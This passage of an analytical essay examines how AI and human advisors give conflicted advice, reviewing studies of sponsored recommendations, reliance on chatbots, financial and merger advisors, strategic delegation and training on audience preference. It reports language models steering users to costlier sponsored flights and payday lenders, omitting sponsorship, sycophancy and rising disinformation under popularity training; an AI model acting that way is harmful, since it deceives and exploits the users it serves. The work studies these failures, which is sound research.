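- leave out a drawback, such as its price;
- send the user to a paid service for a task the model could do itself;
- recommend a sponsored service that would harm the user.

Most of the tests involved booking flights. The model's instructions asked it to prioritize sponsored airlines but did not require it to. In the first test, a user wanted a recommendation between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

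In the second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so in over 90% of cases when it reasoned first. When models brought up a sponsored flight, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves.

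In a third test, the user was in serious financial trouble. The model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when necessary for the user's benefit.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | over 60% |
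| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus steered users toward bad purchases least often but was the worst of the five at disclosing sponsorship, so a company that chose its advisor by one of these tests could badly misjudge how it would do on the others. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to users who asked for help with a maths problem, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of its answers. All the models solved the problem every time, so none held back help to create business for the sponsor.

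Models recommended the dearer flight to users who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. To see what drove their choices, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a + b × (c − s)/w + g × r × s

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The term (c − s)/w is the user's loss as a share of wealth, and r × s is the company's commission. The coefficients b and g measure how much weight a model gives to the user's money and to the company's, respectively. Most models' recommendations varied with the user's wealth, but they varied less consistently with the commission rate, which was 1, 10 or 20%. The request to promote seems to have affected recommendations more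 than the size of the company's gain did. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have made them recommend it more.

The experiment stated the incentive in a sentence of the prompt. It shows that a company running a chatbot can tilt its recommendations with a mild request, and that some models are less affected than others. It doesn't show that a model would favor its provider's revenue without such a sentence, or that any chatbot on the market has one in its prompt. Wu and colleagues also did not test a preference that a company had trained into the model, which could be harder to discover because there would be no sentence to find.

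Some of this behaviour can fairly be described as the models only doing their job, as a travel agency's salesman does when he mentions a partner airline. That description doesn't fit recommending payday loans under an instruction that allowed it only for the user's benefit. It also doesn't fit how GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini responded when Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less, but these two mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

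None of the users asked about delegation. But a company that sells both business advice and an AI hiring system could replace the airline with its own system by changing a few words in the prompt.

People seem to follow such steering when their own money is at stake. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Those who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products spent over a euro more, on average, than those who used ordinary search. Other customers had not rated their purchases any higher than the search group's.

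People who used the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini also spent more than those who searched, although nobody had told these chatbots to raise spending. Zac and Gal think this happened because chatbots tend to suggest well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. If so, a chatbot can cost people money through a tendency its provider didn't choose.

### Reliance that nobody planned

Whatever the provider's business model, reliance on the advisor could grow in a similar way if people give good ratings to answers that make decisions for them and developers train models on those ratings.

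*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations, so that the researchers did not have to read them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a person less in control:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the person could come away with a less accurate picture of reality, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
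- **Distorted value judgments:** the person lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, and may end up with judgments that don't fit their own values.
- **Distorted actions:** the person hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone values or did afterwards. The study therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

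| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe distortion of actions, in which someone hands over many decisions in different parts of life, was rarer than severe distortion of beliefs or value judgments. But the moderate form, in which someone hands over some significant decisions, was about twice as common as moderate distortion of beliefs or value judgments. This moderate form is also the closest to what happens when a manager keeps asking her advisor what to do.

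Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in only about 1% of those about business and finance. Businesses may still rely heavily on Claude, because the study counted only decisions that express a person's values. A manager who lets Claude set every price would not appear in these figures. The study also excluded the loss of skills, except those people need to see their situation accurately or act on their values.

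In 0.048% of conversations, people showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having taken an action that didn't fit their values, often sending a message they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because the study could detect these actions only if the person returned to the same conversation and mentioned them.

The researchers tracked the trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose partly because people talked more about personal topics, but it also rose within those topics. The rise began around the release of the Claude 4 models, though it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. The kind of people who leave ratings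 may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will leave a rating to complain about one.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgment or taken an action they did not really want. Ratings stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it.

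A developer that trained a model directly on these ratings would therefore probably get one that takes over more of people's judgment. The evidence is only a correlation, since each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People often rate an answer before they have any reason to regret it, and some never find out that it misled them. The delay would be much longer for the head of the freight company, who might not learn about bad hires for years.

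Developers rarely use raw ratings alone. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. It chose answers that took over the person's judgment about as often as random selection would have. On these prompts, training with this model would not have reduced the problem or made it much worse.

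### Whether assistants leave decisions to the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It measured six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. One language model wrote 500 test requests for each behaviour, and another graded the answers of 25 assistants. The grader agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual human raters did.

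The test of important decisions is the most relevant to delegation. A user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says that they will act on the answer. They give a reason why the assistant should decide, such as being under stress. The average score was 39%. Anthropic's models scored 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Typically, the assistant expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

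A provider's business model can't explain all of this. OpenAI sold o3 and GPT-4.1 in much the same ways, but o3 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 only 3.5%. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Scores can also fall from one generation to the next. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, such as declining to become a user's romantic partner, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse such relationships, but they had no evidence of why the scores fell.

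The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so more recent models may behave differently. On clarifying questions, the newest models scored 62 to 81%, much better than most older ones. The average was 24%.

A low score on important decisions is not always a fault. An advisor earns credit on the benchmark for handing the decision back, but one that did only that would be useless to the head of the freight company. She needs a recommendation and a clear statement of what she has to judge for herself, such as how much accident risk to accept.

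### Why providers might discourage reliance

Providers also have reasons to avoid giving bad advice. Wu and colleagues point out that a platform's survival often depends on users having a good experience, so showing too many ads could cost it more than the ads earn. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But a provider's concern for its reputation protects users only from harm they notice and blame on the advisor. In Zac and Gal's experiment, shoppers who used chatbots trusted them less than other shoppers trusted ordinary search, but still spent more.

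Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots tell people. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. In the United States, hiding that a recommendation is sponsored could break rules against deceptive advertising. Both cases involve a specific statement or omission that a court can check. But advice to automate hiring is a judgment about the future, so a provider could defend it even if it turned out badly.

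Business customers may be the strongest restraint, because they pay the most and can measure their savings. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. If such customers use AI less, a provider that charges by usage loses money, so it has a reason not to recommend automation that doesn't save them money. This restraint works better for pricing than for hiring, because a company may have nobody left who can do the hiring by the time it sees that the system chose badly.

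OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules against fostering dependence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to avoid fostering reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

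Anthropic's test of whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on AI applies to a manager who wants to automate a department, while a rule about emotional reliance hardly affects her. She would probably endorse automatic pricing after a year of good financial results, but might not endorse automatic hiring once she understood how hard it would be to reverse. The December 2025 rates can't show whether the constitution works, because Anthropic published it a month later.

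A model could follow such a rule in every answer and still fail to detect reliance that builds up slowly. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly check single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The small handovers that Kulveit and colleagues describe would form such a pattern.

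## What conflicted human advisors do to their clients

AI advisors are too new for long-term studies of how much a provider's interests harm the people who take the advice. Economists have studied several kinds of human advisors, who have worked under similar pressures for much longer. Knowing whether an advisor has a conflict of interest is not enough to tell whether their advice is good.

### Pay, pandering and sincere error

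Suppose the head of the freight company hires a human consultant, who wrongly tells her to let an AI system hire drivers without approval. The vendor may be paying him a commission. He may see that she is keen on the idea and pander to her, fitting his advice to what she already believes, in the hope that she will hire him again. Or he may sincerely think the system is good and would buy it for a company of his own.

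The client hears the same recommendation in each case, but the remedy differs. Abolishing commissions might stop the bad advice they encourage. A consultant who tells her what she wants to hear would probably keep doing so if she paid him by the hour, and one who sincerely believes his bad advice will change it only if someone convinces him it is wrong.

### How a known bias makes advice vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes what happens when a rational client knows that her rational advisor is biased. The advisor knows something the client doesn't. He sends her a message that she can't check, and she then decides. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message doesn't itself affect the advisor's payoff.

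In the standard example, the right answer is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let θ be the share of the freight company's work that it would be best to automate, and let a be the share that its head does automate. Then

her loss = (a − θ)²,

the consultant's loss = (a − θ − b)².

The consultant therefore wants her to automate more than is best for her, by an amount b. If b = 0.05, the excess is 5 percentage points.

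She can't trust an exact figure from him. If she took it at face value, he would add 5 points to the truth. If she subtracted 5 points, he would add 10, and so on. But he can credibly tell her which of a few broad ranges the answer lies in. With b = 0.05, there can be three of them:

| What he reports | Best share to automate | What she automates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13% | 7% |
| Medium | 13–47% | 30% |
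| High | 47–100% | 73% |

The client automates the share in the middle of whichever range the advisor reports. He has no reason to exaggerate, because reporting the next range up would lead her to automate far more than he wants. For example, when the best share to automate is 10%, he would like her to automate 15%. If he reports the true range, she automates 7%, which is closer to 15% than the 30% she would automate if he reported the next range up.

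At the border between two ranges, the consultant must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. This works only if each range is 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1. For b = 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so he can use at most three. A consultant with a bias of 0.01 could use up to seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is only one range, so he can tell her nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike, provided they settle on the most informative arrangement open to them.

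In this model the client doesn't automate too much on average, because she allows for the advisor's conflict of interest. But the advice she gets is less detailed, especially at the top of the scale, where she can't tell whether the right level of automation is 50% or 95%. Her typical error (the root mean square) is about 13 percentage points, compared with 29 without advice.

She would do even better by letting the consultant decide, because he would automate 5 points too much every time, which is a smaller error than 13. A small, known conflict can therefore be a reason to delegate. But this holds only because he knows the right answer exactly and she knows the size of his bias. Neither is true of an advisor that overrates AI by an unknown amount.

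### An audit with sound and unsound portfolios

Real clients may not know how their advisors earn money, or may not take this into account. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisors. Some of the portfolios the auditors presented chased returns, favouring whatever had recently gone up. Others held company stock, or were well diversified and held index funds, which follow a whole market and charge low fees.

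The design is useful because different motives should lead to different responses:

| Portfolio | Honest, competent advisor | Advisor who follows the fees | Advisor who panders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases returns | Challenges it | Lets it stand | Lets it stand |
| Holds much company stock | Challenges it | Challenges it | Lets it stand |
| Diversified, low fees | Lets it stand | Challenges it | Lets it stand |

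The advisors encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it, even on clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisors failed to correct their clients' errors and often reinforced those that earned the advisors money.

Pandering alone can't explain this, because an advisor who only wanted to agree with the client would have praised the low-fee portfolio. The advice fits the advisors' financial incentives, but it also fits a sincere belief that a good fund manager beats the market and that last year's winners will win again. The audit recorded what advisors said to clients, so it can't show whether the advice came from greed or error.

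### What advisors do with their own money

Economists have tried to separate the two by looking at what experts choose for themselves. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares the sales of estate agents' own homes with those of other homes. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the sale price gains only $150 if a client holds out for another $10,000, so she would rather the client accepted today's offer. If the house is hers, she keeps nearly all of the $10,000. After adjusting for observable differences, Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. This suggests that agents know waiting can bring a higher price but let their clients sell too soon.

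The price difference may instead arise because agents own nicer houses. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the text of property listings to capture features that standard data leave out. An earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), found that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta sold their own homes for 3 to 4% more, much as Levitt and Syverson had found, but the premium faded once the researchers included the text.

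That is a serious objection, and it makes the case against estate agents weaker than it looked in 2008. It doesn't settle the question, though, because agents usually write the listings. If they describe their own homes more carefully than their clients' homes, and careful descriptions raise prices, then controlling for the listing text would hide some of the neglect that Levitt and Syverson were looking for.

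For financial advisors, the same kind of comparison points to sincere error. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two Canadian firms that sell mutual funds through advisors. The 2018 version covers 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013, and 3,276 advisors whose personal portfolios the researchers could see. These advisors had no legal duty to put clients first and earned commissions on what they sold.

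The advisors made the same costly investment choices for themselves as for their clients. The funds in their own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, and those in their clients' portfolios charged 2.36%. Both groups traded often, chased returns and diversified too little. After fees, both earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments would have. For the median client, who had 23,500 Canadian dollars, that comes to about 700 dollars a year.

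Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the advisors held bad funds only to make their sales talk more convincing. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if the advisor chose to show it. Advisors kept chasing returns and buying expensive funds after they had left the industry and no longer had clients to convince. The average advisor would also have earned more by copying his clients' investments.

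The researchers confirmed that advisors influenced their clients by following those who had to change advisors when the old one died or retired. But the correlation between advisors' own habits and their clients' was modest, at 0.14 to 0.29 depending on the habit. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, also found that advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but it attributed most of the variation in advisors' earnings to differences in their beliefs. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that removing conflicts of interest, as Australia and the United Kingdom tried to do by banning commissions, may lower the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope.

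They add that the conflict may lie with the firm, a possibility that matters more for AI than for the firms they studied. A firm that profits from expensive funds can hire advisors who honestly believe in them, so nobody has to lie. This doesn't explain their own results, since the advisors were franchisees whom the two firms hardly screened beyond checking their licences. Those advisors survived if they kept enough clients, but Schoar, a co-author of the audit, warned in a statement to Congress that upstanding advisors may struggle to compete with those who lure poorly informed clients with exaggerated claims.

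### Merger advisors who earn their fee when the deal closes

Advice on buying another company is closer to advice on racing a competitor, because the client often fears that a rival will buy the target first, and a higher bid makes winning more likely. The bank advising the buyer usually has a financial interest in an aggressive bid too. McLaughlin examined 195 tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from shareholders, and found that over 80% of the fee in an average contract depended on completing the acquisition.

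In *Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments, and the performance of acquiring firms*, Rau (2000) studied acquisitions from 1980 to 1994 to see whether banks gain business by giving good advice or by closing deals. A bank's market share rose with the proportion of its past deals that it had completed, but was unrelated to how well the buyers had done afterwards. A bank that talked its clients out of bad acquisitions could therefore expect to lose market share.

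Rau also found that in 139 tender offers, buyers did worse over the following 12 months when more of the bank's fee depended on completion. His estimate implies that a buyer whose bank had 80% of its fee at stake would earn about 4.5 percentage points less than one whose bank had 60% at stake. He found no such link in mergers, which the two companies' managers negotiate. The leading banks had less of their fee at stake in mergers, an average of 55% compared with 73% in tender offers.

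The evidence for the link in tender offers is only suggestive. The link was weaker after six or 18 months than after 12, and it was not statistically significant at the usual level when Rau adjusted returns for the buyers' size and valuation. Buyers may also offer larger completion fees for difficult acquisitions that would have turned out poorly anyway.

Some of Rau's results favour the banks. When tender offers became public, buyers with one of the leading banks gained about 3.6% against the market over two days, while buyers with smaller banks gained less than 0.4%. Investors evidently liked the deals the leading banks worked on, even though these banks had the most to gain from closing them. But these banks don't seem to have filtered out the bad deals. Their clients completed 74% of the tender offers that investors disliked and 65% of those that investors liked, a difference that could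 be chance. Clients of the second tier of banks completed more of the offers that investors liked, as one would hope, at 91% compared with 81% of those that investors disliked.

More recent work supports the critics. Ecer and Trautmann (2021), in *Done Deal! Do Financial Advisors Create Value in Mergers & Acquisitions?*, found that having an advisor makes a buyer more likely to complete a deal and raises the price it pays. The higher price surprised them, since a buyer's advisor is supposed to bargain the price down. Buyers with advisors also saw lower returns when they announced their bids. Companies may be more likely to hire advisors for difficult deals, so Ecer and Trautmann compared similar deals and used the 2008 collapse of Lehman Brothers, which disrupted its clients' access to advice for reasons largely unrelated to their own plans. They still found that advisors raised prices.

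Ecer and Trautmann attribute this to the incentives of both executives and advisors. The chief executive may want to run a larger company, while the shareholders pay for it. The bank's pay and its wish to please the chief executive then push it in the same direction. The freight company could have the same problem with an AI advisor if the manager who consults it hopes to be known for automating the firm and will have moved on before the bad hires are discovered.

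### How far the comparison with AI advisors holds

Each source of bad advice has a counterpart in AI. Providers earn more from some recommendations than from others, and sycophancy is a form of pandering. Overconfidence and pro-AI bias are sincere errors, at least in the sense that the advice follows from the model's own estimates. The evidence is stronger for the last two sources than for the first. Wu and colleagues got models to favour a sponsor, but they did so by asking them to in the prompt.

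A language model has no use for a commission, but its provider can still select a model that sincerely gives the advice that suits the provider, as Linnainmaa and colleagues suspected some advisory firms of doing with human advisors. Developers build several versions of a model, and if they release the one that customers use most, they may end up with one that sincerely overrates AI, even if nobody asked for that. OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because trial users liked it. Someone who searched such an advisor for lies or hidden instructions would find nothing wrong.

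Researchers can't look at how a model invests its own savings, but they could put it in charge of a simulated freight company and give it the same facts it gets as an advisor. If it keeps a person in charge of hiring there but recommends automating hiring to an enthusiastic client, it is pandering. If it favors automation in both roles, the likelier cause is a mistaken estimate or a preference its developer trained into it, and the test can't distinguish between the two. It may also help to ask whether the provider lets its AI hire the provider's staff without approval.

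A sincere bias is easier to correct than the strategic one that Crawford and Sobel described. Their advisor expects the client to discount what he says, so exact figures become useless. An AI advisor that merely overrates automation by 5 points would recommend 35% when the best share is 30%, and a client who knew about the error could subtract it to get the right figure. This correction could stop working if providers trained the advisor on the revenue it brings in. The advisor might then learn to give higher figures to clients who discount them, and its advice would become as vague as the consultant's.

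It is also much easier to measure the size of the error with AI. Mullainathan and colleagues had to train people and send them to meetings one at a time. A tester can run thousands of paired tests on an AI advisor, changing only the name of the company that sells the hiring system, and publish the results for every client to use.

The greatest difference between human and AI advisors is how many clients share one advisor. The Canadian advisors' mistakes varied, and clients of the 10% of advisors with the worst personal results earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the 10% with the best. A client could therefore gain a lot by switching, but improving the advice overall would mean persuading thousands of advisors. An AI provider can improve the advice that millions of people receive by correcting one model, but until it does, they all receive the same error. If a popular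 AI advisor led every freight company to automate hiring a year too early, each would see its rivals automating and have a new reason to hurry.

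## How competition could select advisors that counsel aggression

Even if no provider wants its advisor to push companies into a race, customers might prefer the advisors that do. Advice is aggressive if it urges the principal to compete harder, for example by matching a rival's timetable, adding capacity or cutting a trial short. The argument that a market would select aggressive advisors has four premises:

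1. Clients compare advisors and can switch between them.
2. Aggressive advice wins in the short run, or at least sounds better than cautious advice.
3. Its costs come later or fall on other people.
4. Providers copy whatever sells.

If all four hold, aggressive advisors gain customers before the harms of their advice appear, and other providers make their own advisors more aggressive. Literature searches found no 2026 study that compared how aggressive competing AI advisory products are, or that tracked whether clients move to the more aggressive ones. The evidence comes from economic theory, experiments with human advisors and clients, and tests of language models.

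### When an aggressive agent pays

A company can profit from putting someone more aggressive than its owner in charge. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) worked out what incentives competing owners would give their managers.

Suppose two freight companies serve the same route, and each decides how many loads a day to carry. The more they carry between them, the less they can charge:

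price − unit cost = 100 − total loads.

If both companies' managers simply maximise profit, each carries 33.3 loads. The margin is $33.30 a load, and each company earns $1,111 a day.

Suppose one owner appoints an agent that treats every load as worth $25 more than it brings in. She could do this with a volume bonus for a human manager or an instruction to an AI agent. The rival sees the appointment and knows that the agent will carry a lot of freight whatever happens. The rival's best response to a competitor carrying q loads is to carry (100 − q)/2, so it cuts back. The aggressive agent ends up carrying 50 loads and the rival 25. The margin falls to $25 a load, but the owner now earns $1,250 and her rival only $625.

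The rival can do the same. If both owners appoint aggressive agents, each does best by adding $20 to the value of a load. Each company then carries 40 loads at a margin of $20 and earns $800. Both would be better off with neutral agents, but neither wants to be the only one with a neutral agent, because it would then earn $711. *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* describes the advantage as available to an owner only while rival owners don't delegate too.

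The advantage also depends on the rival knowing about the appointment. If the rival doesn't know about the aggressive agent and carries its usual 33.3 loads, the agent carries 45.8 and the owner earns $955, less than she would have earned with a neutral agent.

The rival must also believe that the owner won't overrule her agent, which makes the argument weaker for advisors than for agents that act. Once the rival has cut back to 25 loads, the owner would earn the most by ignoring the advice to carry 50 and carrying 37.5 instead. A rival that expects her to do this has no reason to cut back so far. An aggressive advisor therefore brings this advantage only if rivals know that the company follows its advice. Rivals could at least find out what the advice is likely to be, since anyone can subscribe to a widely sold AI advisor and ask it the same question.

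The result reverses when companies offer somewhat different services and compete on price. Suppose each company's markup is its price minus its unit cost, and

loads carried = 100 − 2 × own markup + rival's markup.

A company will raise its price if it expects its rival to charge more. An owner therefore gains from a mild agent, one that charges more than it would if it only maximised profit.

| Agents | Daily profits when companies choose loads | Daily profits when companies choose prices |
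|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | $1,111 each | $2,222 each |
| One owner departs from neutral | $1,250 with an aggressive agent, $625 for the rival | $2,232 with a mild agent, $2,302 for the rival |
| Both owners do | $800 each | $2,314 each |

The head of the freight company might therefore want an aggressive agent to decide how many trucks to run and a mild one to quote prices. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners depart less from profit maximisation when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the two companies' costs tend to move together. Costs would probably move together if both companies automated with the same AI system.

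### Costs that come late or fall on others

An aggressive policy can look good for years and still be a mistake. Suppose that each year, independently, matching every move a rival makes has a 90% chance of gaining a company $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing it $1.5 million. The policy loses an average of $60,000 a year, but 90% of the companies that follow it will have gained money after one year, and 73% will have had only gains after three.

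People tend to repeat what has just worked, even when the success tells them nothing. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) had 307 participants guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar, with advice from computerised advisors that were each equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin flip. In each of 15 rounds, participants received free advice for one guess and could then buy advice from the same advisor or advisors for a second.

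Between 22% and 34% of participants either always bought all the available advice or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their choice from the previous round if they had then guessed correctly. This couldn't help them, because every round had new advisors. About half the participants didn't change their opinion of an advisor's quality after receiving its advice. If business clients behave similarly, an advisor whose aggressive policy paid off last year will probably keep its clients, regardless of the policy's average results over the long run.

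Participants were no more willing to buy further advice when the first piece had named the more likely colour. This goes against the idea that advisors sell more by confirming what clients already believe, though people have little at stake in the colour of a ball. Bregolin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice higher when it matched their own views on investing.

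The harm from aggression can also fall on people who never consulted the advisor. In the freight example, most of the gain comes at the rival's expense, but shippers benefit because the two companies carry more and charge less. If the companies instead compete over how quickly to automate hiring, and each shortens its trial period to keep up with the other, some of the resulting accidents will injure other road users. Neither company's advisor has a client who would complain about those injuries unless a court makes the company pay.

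### What clients reward when advisors compete

Clients can't tell whether advice is good when they buy it, so they may judge it by how confident it sounds. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which people tried to sell their advice, and overconfidence helped them do so. They were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and more so when they competed for customers.

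Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes one such experiment, by the psychologist Don Moore, in more detail. Buyers had to guess people's weights and could see how confident each advisor was before paying for an answer. The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and advisors responded by giving increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers had only one advisor and chose whether to pay. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a stronger effect.

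Other experiments seem to contradict this. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted outcomes such as sports results and were paid according to their accuracy. An advisor offered a best guess, sometimes with a range showing how uncertain the guess was. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with a range.

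Both results can be true, because participants in the second set were choosing between an advisor and themselves. In Moore's experiment, there was also no escalation when there was only one advisor. Admitting uncertainty may make an advisor more credible when a client consults no one else, but may lose the client when a rival offers a more precise answer to the same question. The head of the freight company is more likely to be comparing rival advisors, because she can ask three chatbots her question in a few minutes.

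When the question is whether a new system will work, overconfidence favours going ahead. But confident advice isn't always aggressive, since an advisor can also be certain that a company should wait.

Companies buying advice on acquisitions don't seem to choose advisors by results either. Bao and Edmans, in *Do Investment Banks Matter for M&A Returns?*, found that some banks' clients regularly earned higher returns than others when they announced deals. The gap between banks at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 1.26 percentage points, compared with an average return of 0.72%. A bank's past record predicted its later one, but clients didn't use it to choose.

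Edmans told Knowledge at Wharton that the industry ranks banks by market share and has no ranking by performance. He and Bao consider it logical for a bank to accept deals that destroy value, because those deals raise both its ranking and its fees. This fits Rau's finding that banks' market share rose with the deals they had completed. Economists still disagree about how much clients ignore results, and buyers of AI advice may be more careful.

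### Today's models prefer collaboration

If the market already strongly rewarded aggressive advice, leading models would probably give it. The study behind Rogelberg's article on fashionable advice suggests they don't. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes two of the choices the models faced in that study. One was between taking market share from rivals and partnering with them. The other was between this quarter's earnings and investments that take years to pay off.

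The models repeatedly recommended collaboration, and they preferred the long term almost regardless of how urgent the situation was. Romasanta and colleagues count "collaboration" among words with pleasant associations and "competition" among words that sound oppressive. Aggressive advice may therefore sound worse than cautious advice to many clients. If so, choosing advisors by how good their advice sounds would favour those that counsel cooperation.

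The leaning towards collaboration seems easier to shift than the leaning towards augmenting workers. Changes to the prompt moved GPT-5's answers on augmentation by less than 2%. They moved its answers by an average of 22% on the five choices that responded to such changes, including competition versus collaboration, mainly because GPT-5 was sensitive to which option came first. The choice between competition and collaboration was also abstract, so a model that favours partnerships in general might still advise the head of the freight company to match her rival's three-month trial once she has described how much business she is losing.

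### Training on whatever wins

Providers could train a model on the answers that customers prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to make the text as appealing as possible while staying faithful to the source.

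Each model wrote two versions of every text. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each picked the version they would buy from, vote for or like. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose and discarded the other. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task and had GPT-4o look for harmful content.

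The table gives the results of the simpler method. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50% of the audience's choices.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
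| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% |

El and Zou mostly report the harms as relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute increases. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, which means that about 15 of 1,024 pitches misrepresented the product, up from about nine. Qwen also gained almost no sales, while Llama gained far more with hardly any extra misrepresentation. So misleading the audience was not what made a pitch successful in this task.

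The strongest evidence that training on success can do harm comes from Qwen's social media posts. Disinformation more than doubled under the simpler training method and rose to 4.79% under the other, which also won more of the audience. But Llama's disinformation fell under both methods, to 6.64% and 5.53%, while its posts became more popular, so competing for readers doesn't always make a model less truthful.

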